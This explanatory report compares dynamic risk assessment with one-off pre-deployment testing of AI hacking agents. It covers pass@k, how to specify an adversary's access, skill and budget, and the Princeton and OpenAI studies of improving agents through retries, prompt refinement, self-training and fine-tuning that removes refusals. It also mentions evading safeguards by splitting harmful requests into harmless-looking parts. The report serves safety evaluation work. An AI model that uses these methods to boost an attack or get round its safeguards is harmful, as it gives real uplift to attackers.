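# Estimating what an adversary could get out of an AI agent: dynamic risk assessment compared with one-off pre-deployment evaluation

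## What a one-off evaluation measures and what it leaves out

Dangerous-capability evaluations test an AI model for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. AI companies and government institutes usually run these tests shortly before a model's release. In a one-off evaluation, testers fix the instructions, the tools, the number of tries and the amount of computing, then test the model at one time and record a score. Someone who later wants to misuse the model can go beyond that setup by trying again, paying for more computing, rewriting the software around the model or, with some models, training it further.

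Dynamic risk assessment tries to measure what an adversary would get out of an AI agent. The assessor imagines an adversary with a stated budget, measures how much that budget could improve the agent's performance, and repeats the exercise as conditions change. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach in hacking, where most of the published evidence comes from.

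### Agents and the tasks that test them

A language model by itself only produces text. It needs tools, such as a command line, to break into a computer system, so evaluators test an agent. An agent is a language model that uses tools step by step and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans and works with little or no human oversight.

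The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and a workflow. A simple scaffold might pass each of the model's commands to a terminal, paste the output back, and end the attempt after 20 rounds. A more elaborate one might make the model write a plan first, keep notes, and hand parts of the job to copies of itself. The same model can score quite differently under the two, so any claim about how good a model is at hacking needs to specify the scaffold.

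The most common test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained hacking exercise that the agent solves by finding a hidden string, the "flag". In InterCode CTF, one of three task sets that Wei and colleagues used, the agent gets a short description and sometimes a few files, such as an encrypted message and a public key. It can run any commands before submitting a string for automatic checking. Difficulty varies a lot. InterCode's 100 tasks come from a competition for high school students, while the 200 in the NYU CTF set come from a university's annual contest. CTF tasks are cheap to run and easy to grade, but each covers only a small part of a real attack.

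A cyber range covers more, because the agent must chain many steps into a full attack on a simulated network. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, has experts arrange hosts, services and vulnerabilities into a sequence that starts once the attacker has a foothold in the network. One of its ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so success there was weak evidence that an agent could succeed against a well-defended target.

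AISI's newest range is harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, which Constantin (2026) puts at 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so a member of the public using the released product would have to get around those safeguards to get the same results.

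### From a score to a release decision

Companies run these tests to decide what protections a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds in each area of concern. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

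GPT-6 Astra went through this process in about a month. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that early results did not let it rule out the Critical level, and that it was pausing internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released the model with stronger refusal training and live monitoring (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). A small group of testers got access to the most advanced hacking abilities first.

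That rating was based on several tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of those vulnerabilities had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a second version from 20 more recent ones, on which Astra scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into working attacks.

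The thresholds concern what a model *can* do. A single clean success is therefore strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the setup might have caused the failure.

### Elicitation, uplift and marginal risk

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability at a task. A student given scratch paper, a calculator and a second attempt at an exam will answer more questions correctly than if they had to reply aloud, without knowing anything more. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists comparable aids for models: prompts that encourage breaking a problem into parts, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, a better scaffold, or several copies of the model criticizing each other. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance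 about as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation measured and what a given adversary could obtain from the same model. If a magazine's test driver gets a car to 180 km/h on a short track, and an owner with a long road and a tuned engine reaches 210, the gap for that owner is 30 km/h. The gap is negative for a nervous driver who never reaches 180. It can also be negative for AI, because a specialist team at a testing institute may get more out of a model than an unskilled criminal would.

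But the tester's figure is only a lower bound on what a skilled adversary could achieve. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that this is true of AI companies' own evaluations, because an outsider with a better scaffold, more compute or different intuitions can exceed the company's results. It recommends that companies publish capability results as lower bounds, together with the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) goes further and describes a capability claim without those conditions as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

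Uplift is how much more an adversary can do with the model than without it. It depends on the person as much as on the model, since an expert may already know what a novice would need the model to explain, so evaluators have to say whom they have in mind. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives "novices" with a basic technical background meaningful help toward making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, assumes a user with general scientific literacy but no expertise in the field and no laboratory. It also separates capability from harm, because harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the model's output.

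Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond models and tools that are already available. A new model that is only as capable as one anyone can download may give a novice plenty of uplift over a search engine but add almost no marginal risk. Whether an assessor measures uplift or marginal risk depends on the baseline. One of OpenAI's criteria for closely tracking a category of capability is that the harm be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools and without advanced AI, and the framework again gives 2021 as the reference date. That baseline excludes every capable model released since, so comparing a model against it comes closer to measuring uplift than current marginal risk.

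### Why one score is a point on a curve

The number of attempts gives the simplest example of how a setup shapes a score. Evaluators use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. They could estimate it by running many separate batches of k attempts, but this wastes data. Instead they run the agent n times, count the successes c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

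where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts every possible batch of k runs out of the n. The numerator counts the batches that contain only failures. Their ratio is the chance that a randomly chosen batch fails completely, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of at least one success. Wei and colleagues take the formula from Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), use 12 runs by default, and average the result over all tasks in a benchmark.

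If an agent succeeds in 3 of 12 runs, there are C(12, 3) = 220 possible batches of three runs, and C(9, 3) = 84 of them contain only failures. So pass@3 is 1 − 84/220, or about 0.62. For the same runs, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@5 is about 0.84. All three figures correctly describe the same agent on the same task, but a report that gives only pass@1 will leave a very different impression from one that gives only pass@5.

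The estimator has limits that matter for safety. At k = 10 it returns exactly 1 in this example, because only nine runs failed and any sample of 10 must include a success. When no run succeeds (c = 0), it returns zero for every k up to n, whatever the agent's true success rate. An agent with a true success rate of 5% will fail all 12 runs a little more than half the time (0.95^12 ≈ 0.54), yet an adversary who made 100 independent attempts with that agent would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

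Pass@1 also doesn't determine an agent's success rate over more attempts. An agent that always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the others has an average pass@1 of 50%, and so does an agent that solves every task half the time. With ten attempts per task, the first agent's success rate is still 50% but the second's is 99.9%, which makes the second far more useful to an attacker who can retry freely.

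The right number of attempts, k, depends on the target. A login page that locks the account after a few failures may allow one serious attempt, whereas an attacker who has copied an encrypted file to their own machine can keep trying until the money runs out. Published figures are hard to compare even for one model, because more attempts raise the chance of solving a challenge at least once but not the average success rate. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges in one suite at least once, averaged 59% in a second, and succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges in a third.

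Besides the number of attempts, evaluators can vary how many rounds the agent gets within each attempt, how much text it may process, its prompt, its scaffold, and the model's training. Each of these can change the score.

### What earlier evaluations varied

Wei and colleagues reviewed seven earlier evaluations and recorded which of these things the testers had varied. Four were academic: the InterCode, NYU CTF and Cybench benchmarks, and EnIGMA, a hacking agent with its own interactive tools. The other three were official assessments of new models: OpenAI's system card (the safety report published with a model) for o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a joint report on OpenAI's o1 by the British and American government institutes.

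| Evaluation | Attempts per task | Rounds within an attempt | Prompt rewriting, retraining or scaffold redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode (2023) | not varied | 1 to 10 | none |
| NYU CTF (2024) | 5 | not varied | none |
| Cybench (2024) | 3 | not varied | none |
| EnIGMA (2025) | not varied | not varied | none |
| o3 / o4-mini system card (2025) | 12 | not varied | none |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card (2025) | 30 | not varied | none |
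| o1 pre-deployment report (2024) | 10 | 1 to 100 | none |
| Wei and colleagues (2025) | varied | varied | all three |

The comparison dates from May 2025 and is best read as a record of practice at that time. Its last column is slightly unfair, because people had put real work into some of these scaffolds, EnIGMA's in particular, before the testing began. But none of the seven let the agent's prompt, weights or scaffold improve in response to its results, which is the obvious next step for an attacker after a failed attempt. Even the two columns with entries mostly hold a single chosen number. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers at least raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

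### What a fixed setup is good for, and the two questions it leaves

One good reason to hold a setup fixed is that it makes results comparable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks how long a task (measured in a human expert's time) models can complete with 80% reliability, and it deliberately limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. GPT-5.5, for example, did not reliably solve one long task under the cap but solved it every time without the cap. However, success rates without the cap are so high that AISI cannot calculate the measure. A modest setup that stays the same is more useful for comparing this year's model with last year's than a generous one that keeps changing.

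Fixed tests are also practical to repeat for every release. OpenAI cites its faster pace of releases as a reason to rely on evaluations that scale, checked by occasional deeper investigations. A test with a date and a threshold gives a company a clear point at which it must decide. This matters most for models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download, because the developer has little control after release.

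Dynamic assessment starts with the fixed test, then estimates how far an adversary with a given budget could move the score and how long that estimate will hold.

In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei suggests picturing a bubble around each model, whose size depends on how many ways an adversary has to improve the model and how much they can spend. A one-off score gives one point inside the bubble but not the bubble's width, which can be considerable even for an adversary with less than $36 to spend on computing.

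The second question arises even if no adversary does anything clever. After publishing its first results on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a later saved version (checkpoint) of the same model. That version solved a range called "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Tests also go out of date. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to stay hard for years "are saturated in months". AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected it to stay unsolved for much longer.

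## Specifying the adversary: access, skill and budget

A teenager with a free account and a military hacking unit would get very different results from the same model. Before measuring how far an adversary could improve an agent, an assessor therefore has to specify in writing the adversary's access to the model, skills, budget, any outside help, and the kind of target they attack.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at the standards agency NIST, recommends that developers write "threat profiles" before training a model. Each profile identifies an actor, the chain of tasks the actor must complete, the tasks where the model would help, and the resulting harm. One ability may need several profiles because, for example, a criminal group and a government would use automated vulnerability discovery differently.

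### Access to the model

Most people use a model through a public interface, sending text to the company's servers and getting text back. An adversary with this access can rewrite prompts, build a scaffold and run the agent as often as they can pay for. They can't change the weights, and the model may refuse their requests. The company can also watch for suspicious use and close the account, which limits retries.

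Some companies also sell fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies examples and the company trains a private copy of the model on them. An adversary could use this to specialize the model or weaken its refusals, but the company still runs the training and can inspect the examples.

Open weights remove those controls, because anyone can train their own copy however they like and run it unmonitored. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied this case for OpenAI before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss. They point out that "uncensored" versions of many earlier open models are already online. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gains the same freedom, so the adversary specification for a closed model should state whether it includes theft.

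Access also determines whether evaluators should leave the safeguards on. AISI tested the Astra models with safeguards off, which in effect modeled an adversary who had already got past them without spending any effort or money. For comparison, Wallace and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals, which they treat as an upper bound on what someone could get from the public product by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Testing without safeguards is a reasonable way to estimate an upper bound, but it overstates what a novice would get if bypassing the safeguards takes skill.

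The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests considering every level of access a threat actor might have and finding the lowest level at which a red team (people hired to attack the system) reaches its goal. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to record whether safeguards were on and why, and to describe any attempts to bypass them.

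### Skill

Security specialists often describe attackers on a five-level scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report on protecting models from theft. OC1 covers amateurs, OC2 professionals looking for easy targets, OC3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and OC4 the ordinary operations of leading state hacking agencies. OC5 covers those agencies' top-priority operations and assumes that roughly 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art work for years on a single operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

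The European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) describes an attacker near the middle of that range: about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the target.

The OC scale is useful shorthand, but it measures the ability to break into an organization, not the ability to improve a language model. An OC3 gang may have nobody who has ever trained a model, while a machine learning student working alone could retrain an open-weight model but would rank near the bottom of the scale. A specification should therefore describe the two skills separately. The scale is even less useful for biology because it doesn't cover laboratory work.

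The person who improves the model may not be the one who uses it. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology training data probably took more expertise than a novice has. But if an expert trains a harmful version and posts it online, a novice only has to download it. An assessor who models a novice should say whether that novice can use other people's work.

Some methods need little expertise. Wei and colleagues let the agent improve itself, using the same underlying model to rewrite its prompts and redesign its scaffold. They argue that their methods are therefore relevant to less sophisticated adversaries, who may lack expert knowledge of hacking.

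### Budget, before and during the attack

Published computing budgets run from less than $36 to more than $1 million. The timing of the spending matters as well as the total. Adaptation-time compute goes toward improving the agent before the attack, for example by retraining the model or testing new scaffolds on practice tasks. Deployment-time compute goes toward extra or longer attempts during the attack.

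Wei and colleagues report that adaptation generally produces improvements that carry over to other targets, while deployment-time compute helps with the task at hand. This makes adaptation more attractive to an adversary with many targets. If an adversary spends $900 on retraining and then $10 on each target, one target costs $910, but 100 targets cost $1,900, or $19 each. An adversary with $50 and a single target would do better to spend nearly all of the money on attempts.

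To adapt the agent, the adversary also needs practice tasks that resemble the target, and has to run the agent on them repeatedly to find out whether a change helped. The adversary may be able to gather information about the target beforehand and build a copy for practice, but that takes time and some knowledge of the target.

Researchers often state budgets in GPU-hours. The 8 H100 GPU-hours in Wei and colleagues' study could be one H100 (a high-end AI chip) running for eight hours or eight running for one hour. They used Amazon's rental prices to estimate the cost at just under $4.50 per GPU-hour. Prices change, so a specification should give both the quantity of computing and the price. For a model behind a public interface, a token budget is often easier to use, because customers usually pay by the token.

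A computing budget leaves out wages, equipment and time, which can easily outweigh it. Employing ten professionals for several months costs far more than $36, even before any spending on computing.

### Stateful and non-stateful targets

A stateful target changes with each attempt and can't be restored by the attacker, as with a login page that locks after a few failures. With a non-stateful target, the attacker can retry from the same state every time. For example, if the attacker has copied a program to their own machine, the agent can analyze it, fail, and start over with no defender watching. A target also counts as non-stateful if the attacker can find many identical copies of it.

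Retries only help if the adversary has a verifier, meaning a way to recognize success. Hackers often have a good one, since a correctly decrypted message is readable and a successful break-in gives them new access. In biology, the adversary may have to wait for a laboratory result, and a failed experiment may not reveal which step went wrong.

Wei and colleagues tested five ways of improving an agent. The table shows which of them remain possible against a stateful target. The access column is inferred from what each method changes.

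| Improvement | When the adversary spends the compute | Minimum access | Possible against a stateful target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Deployment | Public interface | No |
| More rounds within an attempt | Deployment | Public interface | Yes, but the agent can't undo mistakes |
| Rewriting the prompt after each failure | Deployment | Public interface | No |
| Retraining the model on its own successes | Adaptation | Fine-tuning service | Yes, with practice tasks |
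| Redesigning the scaffold | Adaptation | Public interface | Yes, with practice tasks |

An adversary with open weights and a non-stateful target can use all five. One with only a public interface and a stateful target can redesign the scaffold beforehand and let the single attempt run longer.

The "no" entries come from Wei and colleagues' assumption that a stateful target allows exactly one attempt. This simplifies the analysis, but real targets may allow more. A login page may lock on the fifth guess, and an attacker who fails at one company can try another that runs the same software. Attackers can also practice on their own copy of that software as often as they like before making one attempt on the real system. So a specification should include the actual number of attempts, whether a failure alerts the defenders, and whether the adversary has a copy to practice on.

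### Whether to allow outside help

Wei and colleagues assume an adversary who improves the agent without outside help, which means using nothing from beyond the agent and its target, such as a stronger model, a human expert or material from the web. The adversary learns only from what happens when the agent acts, including whether it solved the task.

The dynamic risk assessment excludes help from stronger models so that any gain can be attributed to the model being tested. If a stronger model writes the agent's plans and the agent's score doubles, it is hard to know how much of the danger comes from the model being tested. Courts may face the same difficulty in liability cases when they have to decide what caused a harm. Policy is also one reason the assessment fixes the adversary's budget. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered modified versions of a model if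 the fine-tuning stayed within a specified amount of computing.

Real attackers have no reason to follow this rule. They can give the agent a web browser, or read its failed attempts and correct the instructions by hand. Wei and colleagues accept this, and describe their methods as only a small part of what adversaries could do.

Testing a model without outside help is a good way to find out what it can do by itself, but the result can overstate or understate marginal risk. Suppose an adversary's existing tools, including an older model, solve 50 of 100 tasks. The new model solves 60 alone, and everything together solves 65. The test would give a score of 60, although the new model adds only 15 tasks to what the adversary could already do. Now suppose the existing tools solve 10, the new model solves 20 alone, and the combination solves 50. The test would give a score of 20, although the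 new model adds 40.

Testers can measure the new model's marginal contribution directly by giving the adversary a realistic set of tools and running the test twice, with and without the model. This costs more, and the result depends on which tools the testers choose. Testing the model without those tools is still a useful complement, because other researchers can reproduce the test more easily.

### Two published adversaries

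The Princeton-led study by Wei and colleagues and the OpenAI study by Wallace and colleagues both describe an adversary with a copy of the model's weights, but they differ on almost everything else.

| | Princeton | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct | gpt-oss-120b |
| Skill | Little hacking expertise, because the agent improves itself | Technical expertise and knowledge of machine learning |
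| Computing budget | 8 H100 GPU-hours, under $36 | High, for example seven figures in US dollars |
| Training | Fine-tuning on the agent's own successful attempts | Further reinforcement learning (training by reward) on OpenAI's own systems |
| Outside help | None | Web browsing, specialist data, and a stronger model to help make training data |
| Stated limit | No information from beyond the agent and its target | Cannot build a model of this level from scratch |
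| Area tested | Hacking | Hacking and biology |

Even the smallest seven-figure sum is almost 28,000 times the Princeton budget. The Princeton team chose a tiny budget to show that cheap improvements matter, and their result is a lower bound on what adversaries could achieve. OpenAI looked for an upper bound because it wanted to estimate the worst case before releasing weights that it couldn't take back.

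OpenAI's assumption that the adversary cannot build a model from scratch is reasonable for estimating the risk added by releasing gpt-oss, because anyone who could train an equivalent model would gain little from downloading this one. However, the assumption excludes the strongest state programs.

Neither adversary closely resembles the EU's ten-person criminal team. That team has far more than $36, but a seven-figure computing bill could use up its entire budget, and it may have no machine learning specialists. An assessor can't determine what such a team could achieve from either study alone, and interpolating between the two would be unreliable because they used different models, tasks and training methods.

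An assessment also needs to specify the adversary for its baseline models. Wallace and colleagues compared their specially trained gpt-oss with other open-weight models without that training. They acknowledge that this underestimates the worst case for the other models, so gpt-oss may look more dangerous by comparison than it would if every model had faced the same adversary.

### What rules and frameworks require

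Appendix 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires companies that sign it to evaluate models with methods that at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk scenario. They must also match the scaffolds and tools that they expect ordinary users to have. The elicitation techniques the Code lists include fine-tuning the model and changing the test-time compute, scaffold and tools.

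The same appendix calls for elicitation that is at least "state-of-the-art", so a company can't justify weak testing by choosing a weak adversary. But each company still has to describe the misuse actors in its own risk scenarios, and Appendix 3 sets no skill level or budget for them. The ten-person, EUR 1 million attacker appears in the Code's glossary as a type of security threat, and the elicitation rule doesn't refer to it.

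Appendix 3.4 says that evaluators should have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. That is about four weeks, whereas the attacker described in the glossary has several months.

The Code is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission confirms that companies can use the Code to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the elicitation rule.

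NIST's draft guidelines, also voluntary, are more forgiving. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells evaluators to get the best performance they can, then to account for any gap between their own resources and a threat actor's when they interpret the results. Because an organization may be unable to simulate an attacker's time, infrastructure or niche expertise, it suggests giving red teams extra access or an easier version of the task to compensate. This is more realistic than requiring an exact match, but the guidelines give no method for working out how much to adjust a score.

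The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise says that evaluators should elicit a model's capabilities to the level that matters for their question, which is not always the upper limit. Its document does not cover tests of agents, although the Network notes that many of the practices apply to them.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for evaluations that approximate what the adversary in the company's threat model could extract from a model, given that adversary's level of access. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the evaluations should include fine-tuning.

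Outsiders can't easily judge how well companies specify the adversary. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compared eight developers' reported methods with the EU's elicitation rule, noting evidence such as flexible token limits in hacking tests. A list of techniques shows some effort, but it doesn't establish that the effort matched a particular attacker's. Company frameworks are also vague more generally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 risk-management criteria and found a median of 18%. The scores are based on written commitments, so a company's actual testing could be better or worse than its score suggests.

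### An example specification

The specification below describes a small criminal group with an open-weight model called X. The numbers are illustrative, and an assessor should replace them with figures that suit the threat being assessed. If an entry is uncertain and likely to affect the result, the test is worth running at two values, with both results published. The computing budget is a good candidate, since ten times the amount would still be well below the budget of OpenAI's adversary.

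| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often could this group use X to steal a file from a mid-sized company's network? |
| Model and date | Release version of X, tested in December 2026 |
| Access | Full weights, with no monitoring by the developer |
| Safeguards | The group removes refusals and pays for this from its adaptation budget |
| Hacking skill | Two people with professional security experience, about OC2 |
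| AI skill | Can run published fine-tuning software but can't invent new training methods |
| Time | Four weeks, including preparation |
| Computing budget | 1,000 H100 GPU-hours, or $4,500 at $4.50 per hour |
| Adaptation-time compute | Up to 400 GPU-hours ($1,800), shared across all targets |
| Deployment-time compute | 600 GPU-hours ($2,700), or 60 for each of ten targets |
| Outside help | Public web pages and free security tools, but no hired experts or stronger models |
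| Practice material | Public CTF tasks and copies of software that the targets run |
| Targets | Ten stateful simulated networks with active defenders, one attempt at each, no resets |
| Verifier | The agent can open a marked file on an internal server |
| Baseline | The same people, tools and budget with the best open-weight model released before X |
| Left out | Wages, help from insiders, and theft of closed models |

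## Improving an agent within a small compute budget

After describing an adversary, an assessor needs to measure how much that adversary could improve the agent. In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Wei and colleagues did this for an adversary with only 8 GPU-hours of compute. They tried five ways of improving one hacking agent and compared what each achieved with the same amount of compute. Their procedure is a good template for other assessments, although their numbers are now dated.

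### Why hacking suits self-improvement

Self-improvement depends on a verifier, and hackers usually have a good one. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary programming, where a change can pass every test and still break something else, so a person has to review it.

However, a verifier like this doesn't show why an attack failed. Fan and colleagues note that a failed attack may produce nothing more than a dropped connection. An attacker can therefore easily pick out the successes from many attempts, but will find it harder to learn from the failures.

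Hacking can also earn enough to justify a large computing bill. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware victims pay attackers over $1 billion a year, and many companies pay "bug bounties" to researchers who report flaws. Many hacking tasks are also non-stateful, meaning that a failed attempt does not change the target, so the attacker can spend the money on retries.

### The agent as two loops

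Wei and colleagues describe a hacking agent as a simple algorithm:

1. Start an attempt with an empty memory and a prompt that describes the task.
2. The model reads the prompt and its memory, and chooses an action.
3. The environment returns the result, with a reward of 1 if the action solved the task and 0 otherwise.
4. The scaffold adds the action and the result to the memory. If the task is still unsolved, return to step 2, for up to N rounds.
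5. If the rounds run out, return to step 1 and make a new attempt, for up to k attempts.

Steps 2 to 4 are the inner loop, and the repeated attempts are the outer loop. With N = 20 and k = 10, the agent can take at most 200 actions on a task. Each attempt starts with an empty memory, so the agent can't use what it learned in earlier attempts.

Each of the five improvements changes a different part of this algorithm.

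| Improvement | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Raises k, the number of attempts |
| More interaction rounds | Raises N, the number of actions in an attempt |
| Iterative prompt refinement | Rewrites the prompt in step 1 after each failed attempt |
| Self-training | Retrains the model that chooses actions in step 2 |
| Iterative workflow refinement | Redesigns the part of the scaffold that runs the inner loop |

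Prompt refinement is the only one that carries lessons from one attempt on a target to the next.

### The model and the tasks

The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a mid-sized open-weight model, in the NYU CTF benchmark's own scaffold. The researchers removed the scaffold's tool for giving up so that the agent would keep trying, and by default they allowed 20 rounds per attempt.

Most of the experiments used InterCode CTF. Ten of its 100 tasks were unsolvable: seven needed servers that were no longer reliable, two required viewing images, and one was missing a file. The researchers ran the agent ten times on each of the other 90 tasks, sorted the tasks into five difficulty bands by success rate, and drew from every band to make a development set of 54 tasks and a test set of 36. They used the development set for self-training and workflow refinement, and the test set to check whether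 the improvement carried over to other tasks.

The development set represents the adversary's practice copy of the target. This favors the adversary, since both sets come from the same high school competition and a real attacker's practice material may resemble the target much less. The researchers also used NYU CTF (200 tasks) and Cybench (40 tasks), but only to study extra attempts and rounds.

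### More attempts and more rounds

Extra attempts helped a lot at first, but later ones added little. Of the 36 InterCode test tasks, the agent left an average of 15.1 unsolved after one attempt, 8.9 after five and 7.0 after ten. It solved 3.6 more tasks on the second attempt and 0.3 more on the tenth.

Extra rounds helped less. Raising the limit from 10 to 20 rounds reduced the average number of tasks left unsolved in a single attempt from 18.7 to 16.2, and raising it to 30 reduced it to 15.1. On the harder benchmarks, going from 10 to 30 rounds increased the number of solved tasks only from 5.1 to 6.8 out of 200 on NYU CTF and from 2.0 to 2.5 out of 40 on Cybench.

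The agent often wasted the extra rounds. In one run with a limit of 60, it repeated the same message from round 5 to the end. Longer runs also caused more errors. On NYU CTF, the number of tasks that failed because the scaffold couldn't parse the model's output rose from 14.3 to 60.5, and the number that overflowed the model's context window (the most text it can process at once) rose from 13.4 to 31.5.

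Newer models can make much better use of long runs, but they may need to be told to continue. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave two open-weight models up to 2,000 rounds to turn known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Over 90% of runs ended early because the model stopped, for example by declaring that it could get no further. The researchers then told the agents to keep going, and had them summarize their work when the transcript grew too long. The agents made more progress, but with sharply diminishing returns. In rounds 501 to 600, one model was trying to stop in 42% of its replies and achieving almost nothing new.

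Part of the problem was that the summaries often called a goal impossible, and agents that restarted from such a summary tended to give up sooner. Kang and colleagues instructed the model to record these judgments as unproven, and restarted it from a new summary whenever it kept trying to stop. They scored each model by the share of 16 milestones it reached in at least one of three runs. The last milestone was full control of the program. On 21 of the tasks, MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 32.4% when it could stop at any time and 67.0% with the new method, under the same limit of 2,000 rounds.

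The Princeton agent stopped benefiting from extra rounds at 40. Wei and colleagues sensibly advise raising attempts and rounds until the score levels off, but it may level off only because the agent ends its runs before reaching the limit. In *Co-RedTeam* (2026), which tested a team of cooperating hacking agents, runs usually ended after 13 to 18 iterations although the limit was 20, so a higher limit alone would probably have changed little. Testers should therefore also check how unsuccessful runs ended.

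### Rewriting the prompt after a failure

In iterative prompt refinement, the same Qwen model reads the transcript of the failed attempt, the reason it ended, and any earlier advice. It then writes one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The scaffold adds this advice to the task description for the next attempt, so the method needs only one extra model call per retry.

Wei and colleagues found that prompt refinement beat plain retries and called it the method with the highest risk potential, but its advantage in their failure counts is small. After five attempts, prompt refinement left 8.0 tasks unsolved and plain retries left 8.9. After ten, the figures were 6.7 and 7.0.

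The paper reports a wider gap, with refinement reducing the number of unsolved tasks by 58.6% and plain retries reducing it by 53.6%. But the refinement runs started from a worse first attempt, with 16.2 unsolved tasks instead of 15.1. The agent has no advice to follow on its first attempt, so this difference is due to chance, and it accounts for much of the gap between the two percentages.

The paper also credits refinement with teaching the agent to format its output properly, because the number of tasks lost to formatting errors fell from 2.9 to 0.2. But plain retries reduced that number from 2.4 to 0.1, so the advice probably wasn't the cause.

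The worked example also doesn't clearly show that the advice helped. The agent has to decrypt a short text, and the advice is to write a list of likely keys instead of brute-forcing them. The agent then succeeds, but the text uses a simple letter-shift cipher, so a fresh attempt without the advice might have worked just as well. With this model, the adversary gained mostly by trying again.

### Training on the agent's own successes

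For self-training, Wei and colleagues ran the agent once on the 54 development tasks and kept the 33 successful runs. They split these into 181 prompt-response pairs and fine-tuned the model on them for either 5 or 10 epochs (passes through the data). They did not correct the agent's mistakes or show it better solutions.

They report that the model trained for 5 epochs beat the original on the test set across different numbers of attempts, which would be surprising after so little training. The model trained for 10 epochs did better on the development set with one attempt, but worse on both sets with many, because its attempts had become too similar to each other. Repeating nearly the same attempt adds little to an agent's chance of success. The number of test tasks on which the agent got stuck repeating itself also doubled, from 0.9 to 1.8.

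The evidence for the 5-epoch gain is weak. In the paper's failure analysis, the agent left an average of 16.8 test tasks unsolved after 5 epochs of training and 16.6 after 10, compared with 16.2 for the original model. These differences could easily be noise, but they don't suggest that training helped the agent in a single attempt.

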